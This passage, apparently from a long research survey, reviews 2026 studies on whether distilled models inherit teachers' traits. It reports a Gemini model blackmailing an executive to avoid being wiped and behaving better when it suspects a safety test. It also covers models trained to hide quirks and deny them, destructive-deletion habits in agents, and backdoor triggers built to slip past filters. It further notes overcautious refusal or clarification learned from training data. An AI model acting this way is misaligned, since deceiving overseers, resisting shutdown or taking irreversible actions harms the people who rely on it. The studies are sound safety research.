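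On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model complies with harmful requests, the students showed no consistent order. This is weak evidence about whether refusals transfer, because the teachers hardly differed on these tests. Distillation changed the students' refusals whichever teacher they had. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 12.5% of HarmBench requests before distillation and with 20.5% to 22% after learning from any of the Qwen teachers, while Granite became less compliant on SORRY-Bench.

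Tang and Yen also tried an agent test in which the approved tool keeps failing and a harmful one is available. When the harmful tool's name made the harm plain, the Granite student taught by the harm-accepting teacher chose that tool in 74.7% of the scenarios where it used any tool, compared with 68.1% for the student taught by the harm-avoiding teacher. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 30.6% and 25.5%. These differences are much smaller than those on ManagerBench, and Granite's depends on how the test scores unfinished scenarios.

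### What carries the trait, and what removes it

Tang and Yen excluded the divergence tokens, about 2% of positions, from the training loss. This cut Granite's gap from 23.5 to 9.5 points and Qwen2.5-7B's from 27.7 to 19.6. Excluding the same number of random positions didn't reduce Granite's gap (26.1) and barely reduced Qwen2.5-7B's (27.1). So the divergence tokens account for a large part of the gap, but masking them is less effective here than it was with number lists.

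The words that most clearly mark the harm-accepting teacher are "spread", "how", "rather", "round" and "highlights". Those that mark the harm-avoiding teacher include "hold", "outcome" and "alone". Most of these words appear in some form in the endings the teachers had learned. The harm-accepting endings include rounding a risk down, treating harm as lighter when it is spread out, and highlighting a rival tool's risks. The harm-avoiding endings include holding a change and judging a practice on its effects alone.

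The teachers were trained for 24 to 30 passes on 22 short sentences, which may simply have made them prone to using those words. Part of the signal could then come from how the trait was planted, and a disposition a developer trained in by other means might leave a different or fainter trace. But the overlap doesn't explain why a student that has learned to write "round" more often would accept more risk to pedestrians.

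Paraphrasing the solutions didn't remove the trait either. Before any training, Tang and Yen had each of the three student models rewrite the teachers' solutions, and then they trained all three students on each rewritten set. The harm-avoiding teacher's student was still the more careful one in all nine combinations. The rewriting was fairly light, since Qwen2.5-7B kept over 90% of the words at divergence positions.

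The model that rewrote the solutions also affected the student. Qwen2.5-7B became 10 to 27 points less harm-avoiding after training on solutions rewritten by Ministral, regardless of which teacher had written the originals. When Granite rewrote the harm-avoiding teacher's solutions, Qwen became 11 points more harm-avoiding. A student trained on GPT or Claude replies that another model has tidied up is therefore learning from both models.

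The trait passed to the students even in on-policy distillation, which used none of the teacher's text. The gap averaged 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite over three runs. These gaps are smaller than those from training on text, but Tang and Yen tried only one training configuration and didn't tune it.

Developers usually train a model further after distillation, so it matters whether the trait persists. Tang and Yen gave some students preference training on 5,000 pairs of replies, which makes the safer reply in each pair more probable. Granite's harm avoidance rose from 44.7% to 72.5% if it had learned from the original teacher, and from 28.1% to 65.5% if it had learned from the harm-accepting one. The gap between the two students shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0, but for Qwen2.5-7B it shrank only from 14.6 to 12.8.

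The difference persisted, but the absolute level no longer indicated how the teacher behaved. The harm-accepting teacher's Granite student avoided harm 65.5% of the time, more often than any of the teachers, including the one trained to be careful. Even more strangely, supervised fine-tuning on safe responses cut harm avoidance to between 3% and 8% in every student.

### Agents trained on cleaned-up plans

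*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether an agent's habit of deleting things can pass to another model through its plans for harmless jobs. The researchers trained the teacher, a Llama model, on 150 examples in which deletion was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for tasks such as recording the results of a load test. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, such as words starting with "delet" or "purg".

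They trained students on the remaining plans, then gave the students 100 ambiguous tasks that allowed either deletion or milder actions. One such task was dealing with an account that had unusual login activity. The table shows how often each student's first real action was destructive.

| Teacher and student | Before training | Three training runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% | 35.5% |
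| Llama 8B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama 8B to Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% | 25.5% |

These effects are smaller than those in Dang and colleagues' initial evaluation, which used only 20 tasks, so figures quoted from that version are too high.

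Only the last row crosses families, and it is weak evidence. Two of the Qwen students chose destructive actions about twice as often as before, but the third did so much less often. The controls, which Dang and colleagues ran only within the Llama family, also raise doubt. A Llama student whose teacher had learned unrelated harmless tasks still took a destructive first action 16.4% of the time, up from 1.2%. This 15-point rise, which has nothing to do with a deletion habit, is larger than the 9-point average rise in the Qwen students. When the teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible actions, the student took a destructive first action 6.9% of the time. Dang and colleagues think that fine-tuning on short plans teaches a student to act at once instead of investigating first.

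The evidence is much stronger within the Llama family. Dang and colleagues built an environment where students could look things up before acting and their actions took effect. The 8B student of the 8B teacher ended 33.9% of episodes with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for the student whose teacher had learned reversible actions.

They also planted three other traits:

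- **Reaching first for chmod**, a shell command that changes who may read or run a file. Here transfer across families looked strong, with Qwen going from 0% to 45%. But this result comes from a single pass through 20 tasks, and the control was again a Llama student.
- **Giving every user full access to a file.** The student, another Llama model, did this first in 2 of 26 tasks, which Dang and colleagues say they can't distinguish from noise.
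- **Preferring reversible actions.** A Llama student took the reversible action in 82.7% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0% before training. Since the filter removed only destructive actions, this student may simply have copied what it read.

Dang and colleagues checked whether the word filter had missed anything by having a larger Qwen model search the Llama teacher's remaining plans for any hint of destructive intent. The model removed one plan out of 1,200, and transfer to the Llama students didn't fall. One student went from 8.8% to 27.8% after the deletion, which shows how much these results vary by chance.

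Filtering may also have transmitted the trait by changing which plans remained in the data. The word filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased 8B teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers'. The remaining plans covered only 22, 52 and 38 of the original 60 prompts in the three runs. If the pattern of missing tasks carries the trait, nobody could find it by reading the plans one at a time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because transfer persisted between larger Qwen models even when the filter kept most of the data.

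### Sentiment in ordinary answers

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, came closer to an outsider's situation, because one of their teachers was GPT-4.1 and two of their students, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, were open models from other developers. To plant the trait, they used a system prompt instructing the teacher to write with a positive sentiment towards Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The teacher then gave short answers to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 ordinary instructions.

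Two filters removed answers with visible traces of the chosen subject. The first discarded any answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns for that subject. In the second, a GPT model that had been told about the method rated each answer three times, and the researchers discarded the answer if any rating was above zero.

After training, Draganov and colleagues asked each student for its favourite country, leader or religion in 50 different ways. Students named the planted favourite much more often in nearly every pairing of teacher and student, while students whose teacher had not been given the special prompt almost never named it. The main exception was GPT-4.1's text about Stalin, which had little effect. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 refused to take on a Stalin-loving persona.

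The paper's examples support the later criticism that its filters missed indirect cues. In the pro-British data, a stricter judge removed several answers that had passed both filters. They included a list of party supplies with "bin liners" on it and a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love", phrases an American reader might notice.

Such cues are faint in any single answer. A classifier trained to sort answers into five datasets, one clean and four with a planted favourite, was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But Draganov and colleagues found no defence that consistently stopped the transfer, even when they used the stricter judge or had a GPT model paraphrase every answer.

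How open-ended the prompts were made a large difference. Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time after training on as many answers to moderately open-ended ones. This fits with the trait passing by association, since a teacher has more room to show an attitude in a story than in a temperature conversion. Researchers who want a student to inherit a closed model's attitudes should therefore collect replies to open-ended prompts, even if those prompts never mention the subject.

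### How much data it takes

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of training data affects both which trait the student appears to have and how strongly it shows. In the main experiments, teacher and student were both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training data was lists of numbers. The researchers planted in the teacher a love of one of 16 animals, then measured how much the student's probability of naming each animal had risen relative to a control student.

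With 1,000 lists, the planted animal gained the most in only 2 of 16 cases, and the student of a tiger-loving teacher could end up favouring lions. With 40,000 lists, the planted animal gained the most in 14 of the 16. Researchers who distil a model with little data may therefore mistake a similar trait for the teacher's real one, but more data can correct this.

Extra data has to be new to strengthen the trait. When Dong and colleagues fixed the training at 60,000 examples and varied how many were different, the trait became stronger as the number of different examples rose. A more worrying trait also grew stronger with more data. The researchers told a teacher model that it was evil, trained students on its number lists, and had language models judge the students' answers to 300 open questions. The judges rated 2.0% of the control's answers unsafe, compared with 10.7% after training on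 10,000 lists, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000.

Animal and plant preferences passed from Qwen to models in other families more weakly and less reliably than within a family. Number lists from an ordinary Qwen teacher also shifted those models' preferences, so Dong and colleagues could detect the planted trait only by comparing the student with one trained on the ordinary teacher's lists.

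A planted identity transferred more clearly. The researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was Qwen, Claude, GPT, Llama or Mistral, removed all such names from its output, and trained a Gemma student on the rest. In each case, the student eventually ranked the planted identity highest, after 20,000 examples for Qwen, 50,000 for Llama and Mistral, and 100,000 for Claude and GPT. A model may therefore call itself GPT without having trained on any GPT output.

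These results seem to conflict with Cloud and colleagues' finding that number lists rarely pass traits between different base models. Cloud and colleagues trained on 10,000 lists, so some of their failures might have become weak successes with more data. They also looked at what the student answered, whereas Dong and colleagues compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, which can reveal shifts too small to change what the student says. A little subliminal transfer probably does occur between families, but an outsider would need a great deal of data and a well-matched control to detect it.

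### Why one pair works and another fails

An open model from another developer can pick up a teacher's planted trait more strongly than one from the teacher's own developer. The Mistral teachers in *Imprinting* produced a gap of 6.0 points in Ministral, from the same company, and more than twice that in Qwen2.5-7B. Draganov and colleagues trained three more students on text from a Gemma-3 teacher with a planted preference for Reagan. Gemma-4-12B, the teacher's own successor, named Reagan in 6% of answers, compared with 74% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Qwen3-14B.

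Which student picks up a trait most strongly depends on the trait. When the same teacher favoured Catholicism, the three students named it in 38%, 40% and 12% of answers, so the Qwen model went from the strongest result to the weakest. A student that has picked up one of a teacher's traits may still have missed another.

The teacher matters too, though nobody has explained why. Granite learned a gap of 23.5 points from the Qwen teachers and almost nothing from the Mistral teachers, even though those teachers differed from each other nearly as much as the Qwen teachers did. If Tang and Yen had tested only Granite with Mistral teachers, they might have concluded that the trait doesn't cross families.

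A real teacher also has many dispositions at once, and they can compete. When Dong and colleagues told a teacher to love both an animal and a plant, the preference mentioned first transferred more strongly, and the other became visible only with more data.

Mixing teachers also weakens a trait. Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's solutions with the original teacher's. Once half were replaced, Qwen2.5-7B no longer differed significantly from a student trained only on the original teacher's solutions. Granite reached that point at three quarters. In the sentiment experiments, the biased teacher's share of the data mattered more than the number of examples: 2,000 biased answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. An open model trained on replies from several closed models may therefore show no sign of a trait that is strong in one of them.

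## Rare and trigger-dependent behaviours

The traits that transferred between model families were ones the teachers showed often. But some of the behaviours that most worry safety researchers appear rarely, or only under particular conditions. A model might sabotage code only for one company, or behave well only when a prompt looks like a test. The replies an outsider collects may contain no examples of such behaviour, so the student would have to learn it from replies that look normal.

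Most experiments on this question use a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as a nonsense word. The experimenters know the trigger, so they can check whether the student responds to it too.

### Backdoors and sampled text

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to refuse any request containing a trigger. They tried four triggers: the made-up word "BadMagic", the number 86465, the number 19152, and the common words "name", "difference" and "many" scattered through one prompt. They then used the outputs of each of these teachers to train a fresh copy of its starting model and a smaller model from the same family.

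The training data was either 3,000 answers to ordinary questions or 3,000 lists of numbers. Some students trained on the sampled text, and others on the teacher's probabilities for its top 1,000 tokens at each position in that text. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered prompts. The table shows how often the four students refused them on average.

| Trigger | Before training | Text, numbers | Text, answers | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, answers |
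|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 7.6% | 21.5% |
| 86465 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 15.3% | 22.0% |
| 19152 | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 11.8% | 23.1% |
| Three common words | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 57.5% |

Students trained on text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the same models before training (2.19%). Students trained on probabilities refused 20.47% on average, and the larger Gemma student refused 85.5% with the common-word trigger. Most of these figures come from single training runs, but the refusal rates after training on text are near zero for every student and trigger. An API usually supplies only sampled text, so an outsider would usually have to train students on text too, without the advantage of a shared model family.

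Other effects of a teacher's training did reach the student through the text. Mansurov and colleagues trained another Qwen teacher on questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and had it answer the same kind of ordinary questions. Training on those answers raised Qwen3-0.6B's ARC-Challenge score from 50.0% to 57.3%, while a control student taught by the original model scored 49.2%. Their explanation is that training on a test changes the teacher's output in many places, whereas a backdoor changes it only when the trigger is present.

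The students trained on probabilities may not have learned the teacher's exact backdoor. They never used the teacher's refusal sentence word for word, and some gave the trigger as their reason for refusing. One objected that BadMagic isn't a valid SQL keyword. The students may have learned to refuse any prompt with an out-of-place word. Mansurov and colleagues can't rule this out because they compared triggered prompts only with clean ones. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) also tested other strings. When no training prompt contained the trigger, "tq", students responded to it no more than to strings such as "zx", even though they had trained on token probabilities.

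De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) introduced the common-word trigger in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. They first distilled six Llama 2 models with standard backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when triggered. The most reliable teacher complied with 93.3% of triggered requests and its student with 2.0%, and no student exceeded 5.7%. These students were also trained on the teachers' probabilities, but only about 1% of the training prompts contained the trigger words. De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from words that are common individually but rarely occur together. Each word alone makes the hidden behaviour slightly more probable without changing the teacher's reply, and a student trained on the probabilities can learn from many such small shifts.

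Trigger-dependent behaviour could transfer even when the teacher and student came from different developers. A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher answered in French 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% without it. When the hidden behaviour was harmful compliance, however, the Mistral student complied with 20.7% of triggered requests and 21.1% of untriggered ones. It had become less safe in general without learning the condition, so a researcher studying it could not have told that the teacher's behaviour depended on a trigger.

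### Two tests with opposite results

Dang and colleagues, whose deletion habit passed between Llama models, also trained teachers to take destructive actions only when a trigger phrase was present. The three teachers learned this to different degrees:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, destructive first with trigger | 18.4% | 34.8% | 64.4% |
| Teacher, destructive first without trigger | 6.0% | 11.6% | 7.4% |
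| Change in student (percentage points) | −0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |

None of the students inherited the habit. Dang and colleagues caution that these teachers were destructive in only half of their training examples, so the habit may have been too weak to pass on, whether or not it depended on a trigger. This explanation is reasonable for the first teacher but less convincing for the third, whose rate of destructive behaviour rose by 57 points when the trigger was present, though one run is not enough to rule it out.

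Dubiński and colleagues transferred a backdoor between models through unrelated data. They trained a teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, and it did so on 95.5% of those prompts. They then trained fresh copies of Qwen3.5-9B on number lists the teacher had generated, using its token probabilities. These students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, and never on prompts with male names or no name. The rate was 20.2% for female names the teacher hadn't seen in training, so the students had learned something more general than a list of names.

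Training on sampled text also worked, but it took far more data. The students trained on probabilities used 90,000 number lists. A student trained on sampled text used 4.5 million, reached 17.0% at one point and ended at 8.5%. It first answered a female name in French after about 3.4 million examples. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 examples, so some of their text-trained students might have shown an effect with a thousand times more.

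Few outsiders could collect millions of replies from a frontier model, and even millions might not be enough, because this teacher and student had the same starting weights. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test the backdoor on a student with a different base model from its teacher. When they tested letter counting across base models, a Nemotron student of a Qwen teacher scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

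### When the trigger is in the prompts

A student can learn a backdoor from text if the collected replies include some to prompts containing the trigger. Sumit and colleagues trained teachers to refuse when "tq" appeared in a prompt, and put "tq" in 150 of the 3,000 prompts used for distillation. A small Qwen student trained only on the teacher's text refused 62% of the time when "tq" was at the end of the prompt.

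The student may still respond to different conditions from its teacher. The Qwen teachers refused almost any prompt with two stray letters at the end, including 99% of those with the wrong letters. Students trained on both text and probabilities refused only 44% of the prompts with the wrong letters. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of prompts also responded to it in the middle in 44% to 89% of cases, but their students did so in only 10% to 14%. These students had learned where the trigger appeared in their own training data. Researchers who used such a student to work out what triggers the teacher's behaviour would get the wrong answer.

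Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers and the fixed refusal for the triggered prompts. The Llama and Gemma students learned the end-of-prompt backdoor almost as well this way, so the 150 examples were enough for them. The Qwen student refused only about 10% of the time, so the Qwen teacher's normal answers had helped. Perhaps text from a related model is easier to learn than human writing, which left the student more capacity for the unusual examples.

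### How many replies a rare behaviour takes

Suppose a teacher shows some behaviour at random in one reply out of 100,000, and a researcher collects 20,000 rollouts. The probability that the behaviour appears at least once is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{20{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.2}\approx 0.18.$$

If a closed model shows a behaviour in one of every 100,000 replies, and a researcher trains an open model on 20,000 of those replies, there is an 82% chance that the training data contains no example of the behaviour. The researcher would need about 300,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If none of the 20,000 replies shows the behaviour, the researcher can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about one in 6,700. At that rate, a service that answers ten million prompts a day could show the behaviour about 1,500 times a day.

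One example is also unlikely to teach the student anything. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, 150 triggered prompts were enough for the Qwen student to learn the behaviour, but with 60 it responded no more to "tq" than to other strings. At a rate of one example per 100,000 replies, a researcher would need 15 million replies to expect 150 examples. The threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from one very small model and a nonsense trigger. But at the same rate, even the 200,000 replies that Chi and colleagues collected from GPT-5-Chat would be expected to contain two examples.

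Targeted prompts can make a rare behaviour much easier to find if the researcher knows what triggers it. A behaviour with an average rate of one in 100,000 may occur in half the replies on a subject that comes up once in 50,000 prompts. A researcher who knows the subject can write 300 prompts about it and expect 150 examples, while prompts about other subjects would produce none.

Knowing what kind of trigger to look for can be enough to find it. A researcher who suspected that some five-digit number, such as 86465, set off refusals could try all 90,000 of them. This search works directly on the teacher, so it doesn't require a student. Even if a student inherited a backdoor from replies that never showed it, the researcher would still have to find the trigger in the student.

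### Strategic deception and behaviour under test

A model that hides a goal and behaves well under test would be especially hard to study this way. It would give good replies to anything resembling a test, and a student trained on those replies would learn to do the same. Prompts that researchers write to investigate deception are more likely than most to look like tests. The student may also be too weak to tell a test from real use, and then it couldn't switch between good and bad behaviour as the original does, even if it had learned both.

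*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that a student might inherit a teacher's hidden goal without the skill to conceal it, and so be easier to catch.

Prasanna and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea. Their teachers were 14 copies of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had given a secret quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained to deny it. Prasanna and colleagues trained students from the original Llama-3.3-70B on each teacher's probabilities for answers to ordinary prompts, then questioned teachers and students under three system prompts. The teachers admitted their quirks in 4%, 7% and 22% of answers, and the students in 16%, 40% and 65%. The student figures are from whichever point in training gave the most confessions,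 but they report that the result doesn't depend on this choice.

The students didn't seem to learn their quirks mainly from examples. When the researchers trained on text alone, removing every reply that visibly showed the quirk made no significant difference to confession rates. Still, students generally confessed more to quirks that showed more often, either because frequency itself mattered or because it went along with something else that did. The share of replies showing the quirk ranged from about 0.01% to over 80%.

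The gains were much smaller when the student was Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different base, and this matters for outsiders. Prasanna and colleagues recommend using a checkpoint of the teacher from before its reinforcement learning. Only the developer of a closed model has such a checkpoint, so the method suits Anthropic or OpenAI far better than an outside researcher.

No experiment has yet tested strategic deception directly. The teachers in this study had been trained to deny one fact about themselves, and didn't need to recognise tests or decide when it was safe to misbehave. Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing test model reliably evades audits through strategy, so nobody has had a suitable teacher to distil. Dubiński and colleagues used backdoors and cheating at chess as substitutes for scheming and secret loyalties, which they considered too hard to elicit and measure reliably.

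For now, a student's good behaviour is only weak evidence that its teacher has no hidden conditional behaviour. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a closed model has such a behaviour. If it would appear in a student 5% of the time when the teacher has it, and never otherwise, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to about 9.5%. If it would appear 80% of the time, the estimate would fall to 2.2%, but no experiment supports a rate that high for a student trained on the teacher's text from a different base model.

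A student that does misbehave is stronger evidence, but the behaviour may have come from its base model or the training process rather than the teacher. In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, a reader asked whether distilling an aligned teacher could accidentally produce a misaligned student, and the reply was that this seemed "pretty unlikely". That is plausible for a hidden goal but less so for simpler failures, since De Muri and colleagues found that students of a teacher with no backdoor complied with about 10% of harmful requests when trained on most kinds of data, and about 20% when trained on maths problems.

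Even if a student appears to confess to a quirk, its teacher may not have one. When Prasanna and colleagues distilled a teacher with no quirk and pressed the student to name its goal, 16.5% of the student's answers matched a quirk about promoting its developer, compared with 6.5% before distillation.

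## Traits the teacher already had

An experimenter who plants a trait usually makes it strong, and may accidentally change other things about the model. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that looks for differences between two models by sending prompts to both. The researchers gave it Gemma-2-9b, a small open model, and a copy that another group had trained to assume its user was female. The agent detected that the copy gave shorter answers with less formatting, but it never found the planted assumption. A student could pick up side effects like these along with the trait, so planted traits may be unusually easy to pass on.

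Traits that arose in ordinary training are a better guide to what a student of GPT or Claude would inherit than traits researchers trained in deliberately. If researchers have no copy of the teacher that lacks only the trait, they can compare students of different teachers, or change part of the training data and see whether the trait goes away.

### Three traits of Gemini

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team, including Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, did both with three unwelcome traits of Gemini, Google's family of closed models.

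One trait is distress, which the team measured with a version of the test in *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026). In this test, a model is repeatedly told that its answer is wrong, and a second model rates the negative emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. Another trait is date confusion, where Gemini doubts that the year is 2026. The team used 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often Gemini expressed this doubt in its reasoning or answer.

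The last trait is blackmail, in a contrived scenario adapted from Lynch and colleagues' (2025) work on agentic misalignment. In the variant Google DeepMind describes in an earlier post, the model plays Alex, an AI with access to a company's email. Alex learns that an executive named Kyle will wipe it within seven minutes, that Kyle is having an affair, and that the chief executive is on a flight and can't be reached. Blackmailing Kyle is the only way to stop the wipe.

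These traits seem to come from the early part of Gemini's post-training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only supervised fine-tuning after pre-training. The two sets scored similarly on tests of refusal, cheating at programming tasks and ethical dilemmas.

If Gemini acquired its traits by imitating example answers rather than through reinforcement learning, a student that imitates Gemini's answers learns them in a similar way, which makes it a somewhat better proxy. But the team doesn't extend the finding to other model families. One reader suggested that Google may be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety, in which case GPT and Claude could be quite different.

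### Same prompts, different teacher

Olmo 3, an open model, showed none of the three traits after its own supervised fine-tuning. Its training differed from Gemini's in the base model, the prompts and the answers, any of which could explain why it lacked the traits. The team therefore mixed parts of the two pipelines.

They drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's fine-tuning data and made four training sets that differed only in the answers. One set kept the answers Olmo had trained on, which came from the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three used new answers, one set each from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

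Whether students showed date confusion and blackmail depended on the teacher. Both traits appeared in students trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not in those trained on answers from Olmo's data. Students of Kimi and GLM fit the same pattern. Since the base model and prompts were identical, the answers must have caused the difference.

Distress depended on the prompts and the base model rather than on the teacher. It fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and which model answered them made no significant difference. When both models were trained on Olmo's data, Gemini was still clearly more distressed than Olmo. A student trained on Gemini's answers to these 10,000 prompts would therefore have been informative about the other two traits but misleading about distress.

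Even for the two traits that transferred, the student's rate was a poor estimate of the teacher's. Students showed date confusion less often than their teachers and blackmail more often.

Olmo committed no blackmail, but this also means little because it almost never noticed the opportunity. Failure to notice doesn't explain the difference between the Gemini students. The student trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, and was the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

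Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, since Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting weights. But both come from Google and probably learned from much of the same text. An open student has less in common with a closed teacher, so these results may overstate what an outsider would get.

### A few hundred answers that decide the matter

The team next mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's data in one training set. When they chose at random which prompts got Gemini's answers, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini answers was enough to produce the behavior.

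They then chose the prompts by subject. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved roleplay. The results had the same pattern for both traits:

| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
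| Deleted | Gemini's | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's | Absent |

Replacing 5% to 7% of the answers was enough to change whether the student had the trait, but deleting those same answers made almost no difference. This is probably because a replacement shows the student different behaviour, while a deletion leaves it to infer from everything else what Gemini would do. The team describes this as neighbouring behaviour leaking in to fill the gap.

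The importance of roleplay suggests that blackmail may be a symptom of another trait. In the earlier post, Google DeepMind used a language model to read Gemini's reasoning in three tests of ethical behaviour, including the blackmail scenario. Gemini often identified a situation as artificial. It behaved better than usual when it interpreted the situation as a trap or a safety test, and worse when it interpreted it as a puzzle or a simulation. In one case it described the affair, the deadline and the absent chief executive as a "classic puzzle setup" with blackmail as the solution.

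The team points out that this is only a correlation. If the explanation is right, the student inherited a readiness to play along with fiction, and a researcher who studied it for a tendency to blackmail would be studying the wrong trait. An outsider would also struggle to check the explanation in the teacher. Even the team had only summaries of the reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though it could read Gemini's in full.

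Other groups of prompts affected blackmail too. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, where either Gemini or Olmo had refused, increased blackmail, though these prompts made up less than 1% of the data. Nobody reading those answers would have picked them out as a source of blackmail. For date confusion, only the prompts about dates had an effect out of proportion to their number.

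### Why filtering fails

A developer who finds a bad trait in a model can delete the fine-tuning examples that show it and train again, but the trait often survives. The team proposed seven explanations for this, which are also relevant to when a student might inherit a trait that never appears in its teacher's collected replies.

| Explanation | How the trait survives | What the swaps suggest |
|---|---|---|
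| Mild examples | The filter misses faint versions of the trait, and the student generalises from them. | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated answers transmit the trait because teacher and student share starting weights. | Unlikely, because the starting weights differed |
| Persona from pre-training | The student learns that it is Gemini and acts as the Gemini it read about in pre-training. | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
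| Persona from post-training | The student becomes the kind of assistant that would write the remaining answers, and that kind has the trait. | Weakly supported by the smooth rise in date confusion |
| Missing guidance | No training prompt settles how to behave in the test, so the model falls back on pre-training. | Possible for distress, but not for the other two traits |
| Bad prompts | Some prompts, such as trick questions, distort the student whoever answers them. | Doesn't explain date confusion or blackmail |
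| Fixed in pre-training | The student would have the trait after any fine-tuning. | Contradicted for date confusion and blackmail, which depended on the teacher |

The swaps can't show whether the trait comes from mild examples or from a persona formed in post-training, and both may contribute. The difference matters for a proxy because a researcher could in principle find mild examples and learn what the student is responding to, whereas there may be no particular examples to find if the student is inferring a whole character.

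Rosser and Lee found some support for the persona explanation in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), a project that Engels and Nanda supervised. They took a version of Olmo 3 7B from before its assistant training, fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 of Olmo's examples, and chose seven behaviours that appeared. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

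They used several methods to find the examples most responsible for each behaviour, including asking a language model to read each example and calculating each example's influence on the weights. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", but deleting 10% of the data didn't make the model validate feelings any less. The model also used bold as often as before even when they removed the bold formatting from every example.

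The same methods worked well when a trait had a single known source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the data reduced this to 13.9%, while removing the half that a language model rated worst reduced it to zero. This suggests that the difficulty with the other behaviours probably came from how the model had learned them, not from the methods.

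Training on coding problems alone also made Olmo lean liberal and present both sides. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already picked up an assistant character with many such behaviours in mid-training, and that almost any assistant data brings it out. Only 49% of their model's test answers were usable as assistant replies, compared with 98% for the published Olmo, but their result is still a good reason to train a control student. Without one, someone who trained Olmo on Claude's coding answers and found that it had become even-handed about politics might credit Claude with a trait that any teacher would have produced.

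Unlike the other traits, refusal didn't increase with coding data alone, and filtering did reduce it. When Rosser and Lee added to the coding data the examples most associated with refusal, the model began to refuse. A researcher who wants a student to inherit a closed model's refusals should therefore include requests that the closed model refuses.

Choosing such prompts carries its own risk, because a model can learn a bad habit from answers that are each reasonable. For Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), the team wrote examples in which Gemini asked for clarification when a question was too vague. The model trained on them also asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" For the same reason, a student trained mostly on a closed model's refusals could become far more cautious than its teacher.

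The team also tried filtering there. Deleting examples that opened by validating the user's emotions cut such openings from 26% to 20% of the new model's answers. It didn't make the model any less likely to confirm a user's delusions, although the team had expected the two behaviors to be connected.

### Repeating the experiments with open models

Google's researchers could start from Gemini's own base model. In July 2026, an independent researcher showed that much the same experiments work with open models and a small budget. The recipe for distress was:

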